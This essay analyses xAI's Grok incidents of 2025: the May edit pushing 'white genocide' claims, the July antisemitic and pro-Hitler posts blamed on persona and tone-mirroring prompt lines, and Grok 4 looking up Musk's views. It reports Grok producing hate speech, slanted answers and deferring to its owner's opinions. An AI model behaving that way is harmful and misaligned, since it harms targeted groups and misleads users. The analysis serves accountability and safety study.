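Grok's behaviour doesn't fit the supposed instruction very well either. A chatbot that had accepted the narrative as real would have asserted it, but the HBO reply ended with Grok "skeptical of both narratives", and the baseball reply said that mainstream analyses found no conclusive evidence of genocide. Perhaps the real instruction was milder. Or perhaps Grok followed the instruction to raise the subject, but its training to give balanced answers overrode the instruction to accept the narrative. Mark Riedl told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that conflict with other instructions.

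In *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, outside researchers Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) tried to recreate the effect by putting their own text in front of users' questions. They got similar replies with an instruction to "always regard the claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true" and to cite chants such as "Kill the Boer", but they give no counts. One or two sentences could plausibly have been enough, but many other sentences might have worked just as well, so the result doesn't show which ones xAI's prompt contained.

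### Why an order produces irrelevant answers

The system prompt comes before every message, so an instruction in it applies to every reply unless it says when to apply. Suppose the owner of the bookshop adds this line to Max's prompt: "Treat it as true that the shop across the road sells stolen books." A customer then asks when the bookshop closes. The line isn't limited to questions about the other shop, and post-training has taught the model that developers want what they put in prompts acted on. So Max follows the instruction and says that the bookshop closes at six and that the shop across the road sells stolen books.

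Many of Grok's replies answered the question, then started a new sentence with "Regarding" and turned to South Africa. Others skipped the question. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025) quotes the start of the answer: "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial". Czopek describes a similar exchange, in which a user asked whether a post about a pitcher's pay was accurate and got a reply that did not mention baseball. Both users were asking whether a claim was true. Golbeck's photograph contained no claim, so the model may have interpreted "this" as the claim in its own prompt. This is a guess, but it would explain the replies that skipped the question, which an instruction to add a remark does not.

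Grok's replies kept making nearly the same points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer. But Grok also made those points in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a character from *Star Wars*, when a user asked for it. A model could do that if it was writing new text under a fixed instruction, but not if it was repeating a stored answer.

Before xAI's statement, Matthew Guzdial had argued to 404 Media that the irrelevance of Grok's replies pointed to the prompt, because changing the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions. This seems too strong. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version of its chatbot with amplified internal features representing the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Platformer, when a user asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. So a chatbot can keep bringing up a subject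 that its prompt doesn't mention. Guzdial made a better argument when he pointed out that the change had come quickly and looked careless, which is consistent with an edit to a text file. xAI's statement then confirmed that the prompt was the cause, and there is little reason to doubt it on this point.

A persona instruction works differently. The prompt that xAI published after the incident told Grok, "You are extremely skeptical," which names no subject and requires no particular statement. The line might have no visible effect on an answer about HBO, where there is little to be sceptical about, but it might completely change an answer on another subject. As with Max the bookseller, the model fills in the rest from its training. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), published after Grok's antisemitic posts that July, quotes an expert named Hall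 as saying that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". Informed Comment (2025) draws the same distinction between the two incidents, noting that the July lines did not explicitly order the content that followed.

This makes a bad content order much easier to catch. Anyone reading the May line would have roughly understood its purpose, and a dozen test questions about sport and television would probably have exposed the problem. A persona instruction can read well, pass the same questions and still cause a failure on a subject nobody tested.

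Only the text of the May line could show whether it was brittle or worked as intended. If it told Grok to bring up South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, Grok did what the writer wanted. If the writer meant to change only Grok's answers about South Africa and forgot to say so, the line affected other answers because it lacked that condition. Golbeck assumed the latter, saying the answer was coming up "a lot more often than it was supposed to".

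### Who could change the prompt

The May edit came to light within hours because its clumsy wording made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated replies. According to Platformer, the irrelevance of those replies all but guaranteed that the project would backfire on the company. Better wording would have made the edit worse. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, Grok would have given slanted answers only to people who asked about the subject, and few of them would have had any reason to suspect the prompt.

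The more serious failure was in access control. Before dawn, someone could change the prompt behind every reply Grok posted on a large social network, without a second person's approval and apparently without a test. xAI had been warned in February, when a line that nobody should have approved reached users. Babuschkin said then that "the system is working as it should", because users had spotted the line and the company had removed it. In May, xAI again depended on users to notice the change, and this time Grok had been posting in public for hours before they did.

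Many people also doubted that the edit was unauthorised. Musk had been making the same claims about South Africa from his own account, and this was the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an unapproved change for a political slant in Grok's answers. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* said the company's answers "just leave us with more questions". The researcher Renée DiResta titled her essay on the affair *We're All Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This*, after a comedy sketch in which the obvious culprit joins the search.

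One argument against Musk's involvement is that the head of a company does not need to evade its code review, and a person in charge of the project would more likely have ordered the change openly and had it tested. But "unauthorized" only means that the edit broke a procedure, and senior people break procedures too, sometimes because they are in a hurry. No public evidence connects the edit to Musk or to anyone else. The replies themselves and the researchers who produced similar ones support xAI's account of the cause, but its account of the authorisation has no support.

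Software teams normally record the text and time of every change, and the account that made it. xAI knew the time of this change to within minutes, so it presumably had such a record. It could have published the changed lines without naming anybody.

### The reply about the Holocaust

On Thursday 15 May, after the South Africa replies had largely stopped, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok replied that historical records, "often cited by mainstream sources", put the figure at around six million. It said it was sceptical of this figure without primary evidence because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives", but it also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. Rolling Stone first reported the reply (Ha, 2025, *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’*). Extensive evidence, including Nazi records, supports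 the figure of six million, and the US State Department counts grossly minimising the number of victims as Holocaust denial.

The next day, Grok attributed its answer to the edit of 14 May. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes Grok as saying that the change had made it "question mainstream narratives" and that this "was corrected by May 15". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* attributes the same explanation to xAI. But The Decoder reported on 19 May that xAI had not said whether the answer was related to the edit. Some reporters probably mistook Grok's posts for a statement by xAI. If so, the explanation has all the weaknesses of Grok's other remarks about its prompt.

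The Decoder thought the link possible, since Grok's alleged instructions included some about distrusting mainstream narratives. But the Holocaust reply may have a simpler explanation. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes the instructions that the company published that week for the Grok account on X, which include "You are extremely skeptical" followed by "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The reply is sceptical of mainstream sources in particular. By then xAI had restored the prompt to its earlier version, so it had presumably approved these lines. Grok may simply have been following them on a subject that whoever wrote them did not have in mind.

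This explanation needs no unauthorised edit and fits the date better, but it still rests on one reply and a resemblance in wording. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, so xAI may have changed something, or the first reply may have been rare. xAI could easily have tested Grok without the two lines about scepticism, but it published no such test. If those lines caused the reply, it is better evidence about persona instructions than all the posts about South Africa.

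### The promised remedies

xAI's statement announced three measures. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and deal with problems that its automatic systems missed.

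The second measure most directly addresses what went wrong, but xAI said the least about it. It did not describe the new checks, so nobody outside the company could judge whether they would have stopped the May edit. The monitoring team would not prevent a bad edit but should shorten the time it stays in effect. Grok had been posting about South Africa for hours, so a person reading even a small sample of its replies would have helped catch the problem sooner.

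Publishing the prompt got the most attention. It would have helped with the February line, which was objectionable on its face and was found by users reading the prompt. It would less clearly have helped in May, because someone who can bypass review of the live prompt can also leave the public copy unchanged. Publication only works if the two copies match, and outsiders later had limited means of checking that. DiResta said it could be a good step or "transparency theater that ends quickly". Platformer also wondered whether xAI would follow through, noting that the company had just missed its own deadline for a finished AI safety framework.

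Grok's answers about Musk and Trump softened in April, and even an accurate public prompt would not have shown why. The Decoder suggested that xAI might be using other controls, such as further training or adjusting the probabilities of particular outputs. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about these controls too.

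## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the lines blamed for them

After the May incident, xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review. In July, according to xAI, an update to the surrounding software started adding old instructions to the prompt. For the next 16 hours, the Grok account on X posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI later reported that it had run ablations and identified three lines as responsible. All three are persona or tone instructions, so this case bears more directly on such instructions than the two earlier Grok incidents. But xAI published no figures, and some of Grok's antisemitic posts came before the update.

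### The order of events

Reports of the incident give conflicting dates, partly because their writers were in different time zones. For example, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) dates xAI's notice that it was removing posts to Wednesday 9 July. Czopek puts it at about 7 PM Eastern time on Tuesday, when it was already Wednesday in Germany, where Burke's article appeared. The table below uses Pacific time, as xAI did.

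| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Saturday 5 or Sunday 6 July | Grok tells users that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood |
| Sunday 6 July, 4:01 PM | xAI adds a line about "politically incorrect" claims to its public prompt |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 PM | A code update starts adding old instructions to Grok's prompt on X |
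| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices the bad replies and begins to investigate |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI switches off Grok's replies on X |
| Tuesday 8 July, afternoon or evening | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt |
| Wednesday 9 July | Musk says Grok was too compliant; xAI releases Grok 4 |
| Friday 11 July, late | xAI apologises and names three lines (Saturday 12 July in the eastern US) |
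| Saturday 12 July | Musk blames the underlying model |

xAI gave the times for the code update and the shutdown in its statement, which a web page called *groks instructies* reproduces. The time of the change to the public prompt comes from The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. From 11 PM to 3:13 PM is 16 hours and 13 minutes, which matches the 16 hours that xAI said the update was active. The apology appeared late on Friday night according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and early on Saturday according to a CNN report that KEYT carried. Both fit a time shortly before midnight in California.

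Musk had been promising for weeks to change Grok. *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (Berkowitz, 2025) traces the upgrade to an argument in mid-June, after a gunman killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman. Musk blamed the far left, and Grok told users that the evidence did not support him. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and added, "Working on it." He then asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training. *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (Axios, 2025) reports that their suggestions included Holocaust denial. xAI may therefore have changed the model's weights as well as its prompt before 4 July, when Musk announced the upgrade and said only that users should notice a difference.

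### What Grok posted

The posts that made the news on 8 July began with an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, apparently to provoke people. When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named Steinberg and said of the surname, "Every damn time", a phrase antisemites use to blame Jews for whatever they are complaining about. The identification was also wrong. NPR found what looked like the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods.

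Another user asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. Grok chose Hitler, then described the measures of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself MechaHitler, the name of a character in the video game Wolfenstein. The Forward, a Jewish newspaper in New York, reported that Grok had written a detailed rape fantasy about Will Stancil, a liberal commentator.

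A Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok on 9 July over vulgar insults to President Erdoğan and others (Value the Markets, *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*). Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. On 21 July, 14 US senators and two representatives wrote to Musk to complain that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, and to ask whether any test before the update had shown signs of antisemitism (Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)).

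### The Hollywood posts came first

The earlier exchange began when a user posted that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know". Another user asked Grok what there was to know, and its answer included propaganda, "anti-white stereotypes" and forced diversity. A third user asked whether a particular group was putting these themes into films. Grok said yes, adding that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and that critics connected this with progressive content. In June, according to the technology site eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

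The date of this exchange matters because xAI's explanation covers only what happened after 11 PM on Monday 7 July. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Upgraded AI Is Spewing Antisemitic Propaganda* (2025) shows the posts dated 6 July. MobileSyrup (2025) does too, and includes a 7 July post in which Grok defended its remarks about Hollywood. The Forward also places the exchange on Sunday 6 July. But Axios dates the remark about executives to Saturday 5 July, and Berkowitz says the exchange began that day.

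A time difference would explain the disagreement, since a post from late Saturday evening in California is dated Sunday in New York and London. In that case, the Hollywood posts also came more than half a day before the change to the public prompt. If the posts date from Sunday in Pacific time, some could have followed that change. But even a post from the last minute of Sunday would have come 23 hours before the code update, so the update can't have caused the Hollywood posts, and xAI's account is incomplete.

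It could still explain why Grok became so much worse. In the Hollywood exchange, Grok attributed most of its claims to "critics" and "theories", and made the worst one in response to a leading question. On 8 July it praised Hitler in its own voice. The blogger thezvi drew this distinction in *No, Grok, No*, before xAI had offered any explanation.

Something else had evidently changed over the weekend. Gizmodo describes a reply in which Grok, asked about Musk's contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, answered in the first person as if it were Musk. Grok also blamed Donald Trump's budget cuts for deaths in the Texas floods, so its politics were not uniformly right-wing. These errors don't point to one cause, but they make it unlikely that Grok was working normally until Monday night.

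### The public line about politically incorrect claims

Two new lines in Grok's public prompt attracted attention. They instructed it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that those claims were "well substantiated".

Journalists first linked these lines to Grok's partisan replies. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cited a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". The article came out at 7:53 AM Pacific time on 8 July and does not mention Hitler. As the antisemitic posts spread that day, other reports linked them to the same lines. TechYes' *Grok antisemitic hitler posts elon musk x xai* describes the line about political incorrectness right after the MechaHitler posts. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which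 trains journalists, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

This is true of language models in general, but the timing doesn't fit well here. The line had been in the public prompt for about 31 hours before the code update, and reporters date the praise for Hitler to 8 July. Grok's slanted answers may also have started before the public prompt changed. When Grok criticised the Democrats, a user whom thezvi quotes replied that the public prompts had not changed. If so, either the slant had a different cause, or xAI had changed the live prompt before it updated the public copy. The Verge warned in its report on the new lines that xAI might have made other, unpublished changes.

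The content of the line doesn't fit the posts well either. It permits factual claims on the condition that they are substantiated. A model that applied the condition loosely might repeat a conspiracy theory about Hollywood. It is harder to see how the line would lead to a rape fantasy or vulgar abuse of the Turkish president, since neither is a claim that could be substantiated.

xAI's later conduct suggests that the company did not consider the line dangerous. It removed the line on 8 July, but the prompt it published after the apology contained a similar one. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the new version, which requires "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI would presumably not have restored the permission if its ablations had pointed to it, although the stricter condition may show some unease.

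Thezvi doubted that the line could have caused the posts on its own, and was confident, without testing it, that adding the line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have produced nothing similar. Wyatt Walls, who had posted the screenshot of the February line, pointed to a larger edit two days earlier, which had removed warnings to treat X posts and search results with caution. This deletion is a more plausible cause than the line that attracted attention, because a chatbot reading a quarrel is more likely to accept what the participants say if it is no longer warned to be cautious.

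The public line could also have contributed to the posts without being enough to cause them on its own. xAI said that the code update "appended" the old instructions, which suggests that the existing prompt stayed in place. If so, Grok's prompt contained both a line permitting politically incorrect claims and an instruction not to worry about offending the politically correct. xAI did not say whether it had tested the two together.

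### The old instructions

According to xAI, a change upstream of the bot caused the software that assembles Grok's prompt on X to include "deprecated" instructions, which the developers had retired but not deleted. xAI said that it normally tests each model on its own and then in the bot with its prompt. A code update that nobody regarded as a prompt change might well have bypassed those tests. The checks that xAI promised in May might not have caught it either, because they covered employees' edits to the prompt.

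xAI published 11 retired instructions. Several are harmless, such as telling Grok to reply in the language of the post and not to promise users any action. Others describe a character. One calls Grok a "maximally based and truth seeking AI". "Based" is internet slang for holding opinions without caring who objects, and it is especially popular on the political right. Another contains the words "You are extremely skeptical", which also stood in the prompt that xAI published in May, so at least part of the set had once been in regular use.

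After its ablations, xAI blamed three of the 11:

- A persona instruction told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", after telling it that it tells things as they are.
- A tone instruction read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- Another tone instruction told Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat information already in the post.

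xAI described two effects. The lines made Grok "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" so that its reply would engage the user. They also made it reinforce any leanings that users had already brought into a thread, including hatred, because it gave more weight to matching the earlier posts than to answering responsibly or refusing.

In a hypothetical thread, several people are sneering at an activist because of her surname, and someone tags Grok to ask who she is. An assistant with an ordinary prompt would probably identify her or say that it could not. Under the second line, Grok is supposed to reflect the tone of what it reads, so the sneering in effect becomes part of its instructions. The persona line removes one reason to hold back. The third line discourages the careful manner that post-training gives an assistant, because people in an angry thread don't write that way.

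The ban on repetition may have made matters worse, although xAI did not discuss this. A reply that has to match the tone of an insinuating post without repeating its content can go further than the post did. The reply then becomes part of the thread, so when the next user asks what Grok meant, Grok has its own insinuation to continue as well as everyone else's. Thezvi suggested a similar process, in which a model that has produced one ugly statement predicts what the author of such a statement would write next. Bing's chatbot also increasingly continued its own emotional writing in its conversation with Kevin Roose.

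There is good reason to accept xAI's explanation for most of what happened on 8 July. The praise for Hitler coincided closely with the update. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, and thezvi had heard of no similar trouble in the private Grok tab. KEYT reported that the private tab kept working after xAI had frozen the public account. If both used the same model, the cause included what xAI or X users fed into it, not just the weights. But private chats also lack the hostile threads found on X, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update.

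One of Grok's posts suggests that the persona line containing "based" also affected its replies, though xAI did not include that line among the three it blamed. Explaining its choice of the name MechaHitler, Grok described itself as "engineered for maximum based output". Thezvi quoted these words two days before xAI revealed that the prompt had contained the phrase "maximally based". Grok and its fans often used the word "based", so the match may be a coincidence, but it resembles the way Bing's replies repeated words from its prompt.

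Copying users does not explain all of the posts. Engadget reported that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. The question about the woman in the screenshot was neutral, although the surrounding posts may not have been. The name MechaHitler fits the mirroring theory better, because users seem to have offered it to Grok as one of two names to choose from. A chatbot that only copied its users would not have produced the unprompted references, so the persona line or Grok's training must also have contributed.

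### What xAI left out

xAI's statement came from the Grok account, and Willison (2025), quoting its passage on the ablations, described it as @grok "presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". An explanation that a chatbot wrote about itself would be worth very little. Maginative (2025) judged that people at the company had written this one, which seems right, since it gives times and technical details that the bot had no access to.

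xAI reported the result of "multiple ablations and experiments", but did not say how many threads it used, how many replies it generated for each, or what it counted as a bad reply. It gave no failure rate for the full prompt or for the prompt with each line removed in turn.

These figures matter because the failure may have been uncommon even on 8 July. Suppose the full set of instructions produced a hateful reply 2% of the time. A tester who removed one irrelevant line and generated 50 replies would have a 36% chance of seeing no hateful replies (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and might wrongly blame that line. With 1,000 replies, this would almost never happen. Readers cannot tell whether xAI ran tests on that scale.

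It is also unclear whether the lines acted singly or together. xAI called them "operative lines" and described their effects jointly. Each may have been enough to cause hateful replies, or nearly harmless until combined with another. If the lines worked only in combination, a developer could keep any one of them but would need to test pairs. xAI could easily have tested all eight combinations of the three lines.

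The word "deprecated" implies that xAI had used the three lines before, although Willison found that the line about offending people is missing from the history of its published prompts. If all three had previously run together for weeks without making Grok praise Hitler, something newer must have combined with them, such as the model, the public line of 6 July or the missing warnings about X posts. They could still be the whole cause if they had never run together before. xAI could settle this by giving the dates when it first used and then retired each line.

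xAI's quotations from the prompt also vary slightly. The list of old instructions has "You tell like it is", but the list of blamed lines has "You tell it like it is". xAI also quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context", which appears in neither list. These are probably copying errors, but they would hinder anyone trying to replay the prompt.

After the ablations, xAI deleted the whole set of old instructions and simulated the threads that had led to the bad replies. This was a sensible way to check that the new system no longer failed on those threads. But a successful replay could not show that the three lines were to blame, because xAI had removed all 11 instructions and rebuilt much of the surrounding system. xAI did not mention replaying the Hollywood exchange, which would have been an especially useful test because the old instructions were not in the prompt at the time.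 If the repaired Grok had given the same answers about Jewish executives, xAI would have known that it had a second problem.

### Musk's two explanations

On 9 July, two days before xAI's statement, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". His explanation fits both the Hollywood exchange, in which Grok agreed with a leading question, and the choice of the name MechaHitler. It also overlaps with xAI's theory, since matching the tone of a hostile post is a way of pleasing its author.

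Musk's explanation that Grok was too compliant has two weaknesses if it is treated as separate from the prompt lines. It puts much of the responsibility on users, although Grok volunteered some of the remarks, and it does not explain the timing. X users had been trying to provoke Grok for as long as it had been on the site, so if compliance was the cause, something must have made Grok more compliant that week. xAI's three lines could have done that. If they did, the compliance Musk described was an effect of the prompt, and the ablations identified part of the cause.

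On 12 July Musk instead blamed the foundation model, which is the product of the first and largest stage of training. He wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler, and that he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected a later foundation model to do much better.

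xAI had said the opposite only hours before: the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk's version can't explain why the worst posts started on the night of 7 July or stayed out of the private tab, because the training data was the same before and after. But the two statements are less contradictory if they answer different questions. The update explains why Grok failed when it did. The training may explain why a few lines about frankness and tone were enough to bring out praise for Hitler, when they could have produced nothing worse than bad jokes. Musk may also have been thinking of Grok 4, which xAI had just released and whose prompt contained a similar line about politically incorrect claims.

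Another possible cause is fine-tuning, a limited round of extra training on top of the foundation model. Before xAI gave its explanation, thezvi considered this the most likely cause, with the prompt changes contributing. The post refers to research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many others. If xAI had trained Grok on politically provocative material before 4 July, the effect could have spread in this way. That would account for the Hollywood posts, which none of the other explanations accounts for well. The only public evidence for this explanation is Musk's talk of retraining and his request for divisive facts.

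A pseudonymous poster called roon, whom thezvi quotes, thinks that a model told in its prompt to be right-wing will become "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", because instructions don't easily override a worldview that training has built in. No measurements support this opinion, but it describes the Grok of that weekend fairly well, since Grok condemned both the Democrats and Trump's budget cuts within a few days.

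### Tone mirroring in a million posts

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside evidence on tone mirroring. It covers 182,707 public threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025, with 1,098,394 posts by users and the chatbot. Detoxify, a program that scores text for insults, obscenity, threats and similar faults, flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or about 0.09%. Three annotators read all 366 to see what had led to them.

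The annotators found two patterns. In persona adoption, the user asked Grok to play a character. For example, one user asked it to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal into English with swear words, in the manner of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok did. In tone mirroring, Grok matched the user's tone without being asked to. A user who had asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water swore at Grok, and Grok replied with a correct explanation of muscle proteins, full of swear words. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the model treats a style as an instruction, even when the style carries content it would otherwise refuse to produce.

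This supports the mechanism xAI described, since it shows Grok copying hostile language in ordinary use. One insulting reply they reproduce concerns events of 17 March, almost four months before the code update, so Grok's tendency to be abusive was not new in July. It may have come from the model, or from the same old instructions when they were still in use.

But the study gives little evidence of how strong the tendency was. The annotators worked back from replies that had gone wrong, and they did not report how many of the 366 fit each pattern or how often users swore at Grok and received a polite answer. Without those counts, nobody can calculate how much a hostile message raises the chance of a hostile reply. The study was also done without access to the prompts in force, so it can't separate the effect of an instruction to reflect tone from a tendency the model would have had anyway.

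The researchers treat their rate of 0.09% as a lower bound because of survivorship bias. Users and X had deleted many posts before collection, and the researchers recovered every message in only 89.7% of threads. xAI was also removing Grok's worst posts on the evening of 8 July, so the figure does not describe that day either.

They also collected fewer conversations in July and the first week of August, about 150 for each six-hour period instead of the usual maximum of 300, while they adjusted their software. The 16 hours of the update cover fewer than three of these periods, so the sample can include only about 400 conversations from the episode, even before deletions. Those hours are also about 0.3% of the seven months, so a severe failure confined to them would barely change the overall rate.

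The detection software, Detoxify, may also have hidden the failure. It flagged 150 replies as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insulting and 36 as sexually explicit. It flagged none as an attack on someone's identity, although Grok's remarks about Jewish surnames were such attacks. Those replies may all have been gone by the time of collection. But the researchers categorized only replies that scored above 0.9 for general toxicity, and a calmly worded insinuation about a surname might not score that high. Software detects swearing much more easily than coded hatred, so mirrored swearing may be overrepresented among the 366.

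### Testing the lines on other models

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to reproduce the failure with xAI's three lines, on Grok or any other model, even though xAI had published the text. After the May incident, Foulds, Feldman and Pan produced similar replies within days by guessing at the hidden instruction. The closest test to a reproduction, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, was by The New York Times, which ran xAI's published prompts on Grok to measure its politics but did not use the blamed lines.

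In an informal check the morning after the posts, The Forward asked Grok again which historical figure was best suited to deal with racial hatred. Grok recommended Nelson Mandela, followed by Martin Luther King Jr. and Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel. This probably doesn't show that the repair had worked, because xAI had frozen the public account the evening before, and the newspaper probably used the private tab, which had not failed.

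A useful test would give several models the 11 old instructions and the public prompt of 6 July, then show them threads with different levels of hostility. Most of the original threads are gone, but a tester could write similar ones from the surviving screenshots. The tester would then repeat the test with the three lines removed, one at a time and in combination. If Claude and ChatGPT also began to praise Hitler, the wording would be dangerous in almost any chatbot. If only Grok did, thezvi's prediction would look right, and Musk's complaint about the underlying model would deserve more weight than xAI gave it.

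## Grok 4 and the political effect of successive prompts, July 2025

xAI blamed three lines in Grok's prompt for the posts of 8 July. Grok 4, the model it released late the following evening, soon failed in two ways that no known line of its prompt called for. One version gave its surname as Hitler, and the ordinary version sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion when users asked for its own. xAI responded to both failures by adding sentences to the prompt. During the same days it was also removing, restoring and rewording lines that affected Grok's politics, and The New York Times later measured their effect by running the old prompts again.

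### A surname found on the web

In both failures, the prompt lacked an instruction that the situation needed, and the model responded in a way its developer did not want. The surname answer first drew wide attention as a joke. Hayden Field of The Verge, in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, reports that Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month, gave its surname as "Hitler" over the weekend of 12 July. xAI explained in a statement on 15 July, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet and found "a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler.'"

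Grok 4's ordinary prompt opens with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", gives no other name, and encourages deep searches of X. Looking up a surname and trusting the results would have been sensible if the question had been about someone else, such as a footballer. But that week the web was full of posts and headlines about the name Grok had given itself on 8 July, and the model treated them as information about who it was. The earlier failure therefore helped cause this one through the search results, even though xAI had already deleted the instructions it blamed for the earlier failure.

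Some coverage conflated Grok's answers about its surname with its antisemitic responses in general. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* presents Grok's lack of a surname as xAI's explanation for all of these responses, but the lack of a surname explains only the answers about the name.

Outsiders can't fully check xAI's account because they have never had a reliable copy of Grok 4 Heavy's system prompt. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) relays a report that Heavy, unlike regular Grok 4, refused to show its prompt, though this may have been a display bug. Another user got some prompt text out of Heavy, but Willison thought Heavy might have found the regular Grok 4 prompt by searching for it, which would be another case of the model looking up information about itself.

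### Looking up the owner's opinion

The second failure left better evidence, because Grok 4 displays a summary of its reasoning. In *Grok* (2025), Willison describes asking it on 11 July for a one-word answer to whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok wrote that it had no personal opinions but was built to seek truth, and that a search might help because the topic was controversial. It then searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

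Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and, separately, for the instructions to its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, although many people had first suspected a hidden instruction to follow him. Willison's saved copy of the prompt (simonw, 2025) includes a line allowing Grok to disclose its instructions if the user explicitly asks, which a company hiding something there would be unlikely to include. A commenter pointed out that this copy left out the descriptions of Grok's tools.

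Willison guessed that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked for Musk's views when asked for an opinion it did not have. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". The reasoning Willison recorded mentions Musk's influence but not alignment with the company, so xAI either inferred that motive or took it from other conversations.

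Grok seems to have searched for Musk's views only when asked for its own view on a controversial subject. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok exceeded the one-word limit, ran five searches and produced a table of each side's arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok also looked for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

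It is unknown how often Grok searched for Musk's views before answering. Willison had seen two other examples, and one in which Grok instead searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". The Associated Press also reports only that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's views, in *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, published in the Daily Herald.

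The prompt did include some guidance on such questions. It told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a controversial question required a search, and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. It also encouraged wide searches of X for information about specific users. Together, these instructions may have steered Grok away from newspapers and towards the posts of particular people. An ablation that removed each instruction separately could test this.

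Removing instructions from the prompt could not test the effect of the missing one. A tester would have to add a candidate sentence and see whether the failure stopped. Several different sentences might stop it, such as "You have no political opinions" or "Never search for posts by Elon Musk", so success with one would show that it prevents the failure, but not that its absence was the only cause.

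### The sentences xAI added

xAI began patching before it made its statement. By 13 July, according to The Decoder, a developer's comment in the prompt noted that drawing Grok's preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The company evidently regarded the prompt as a temporary place for the repair.

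The main addition on 15 July required Grok's responses to come from "independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another line stated that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" for questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and instructed Grok to avoid searching in these cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

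The identity line may be a few days older than the statement. It appears in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an outsider's copy of Grok 4's prompt dated only by its file name. The copy lacks the line about independent analysis, as we would expect if it predates 15 July. The Decoder's report on xAI's apology also describes a revised prompt telling Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values", a phrase from the identity line. xAI probably wrote the identity line over the weekend, as soon as the surname answers appeared.

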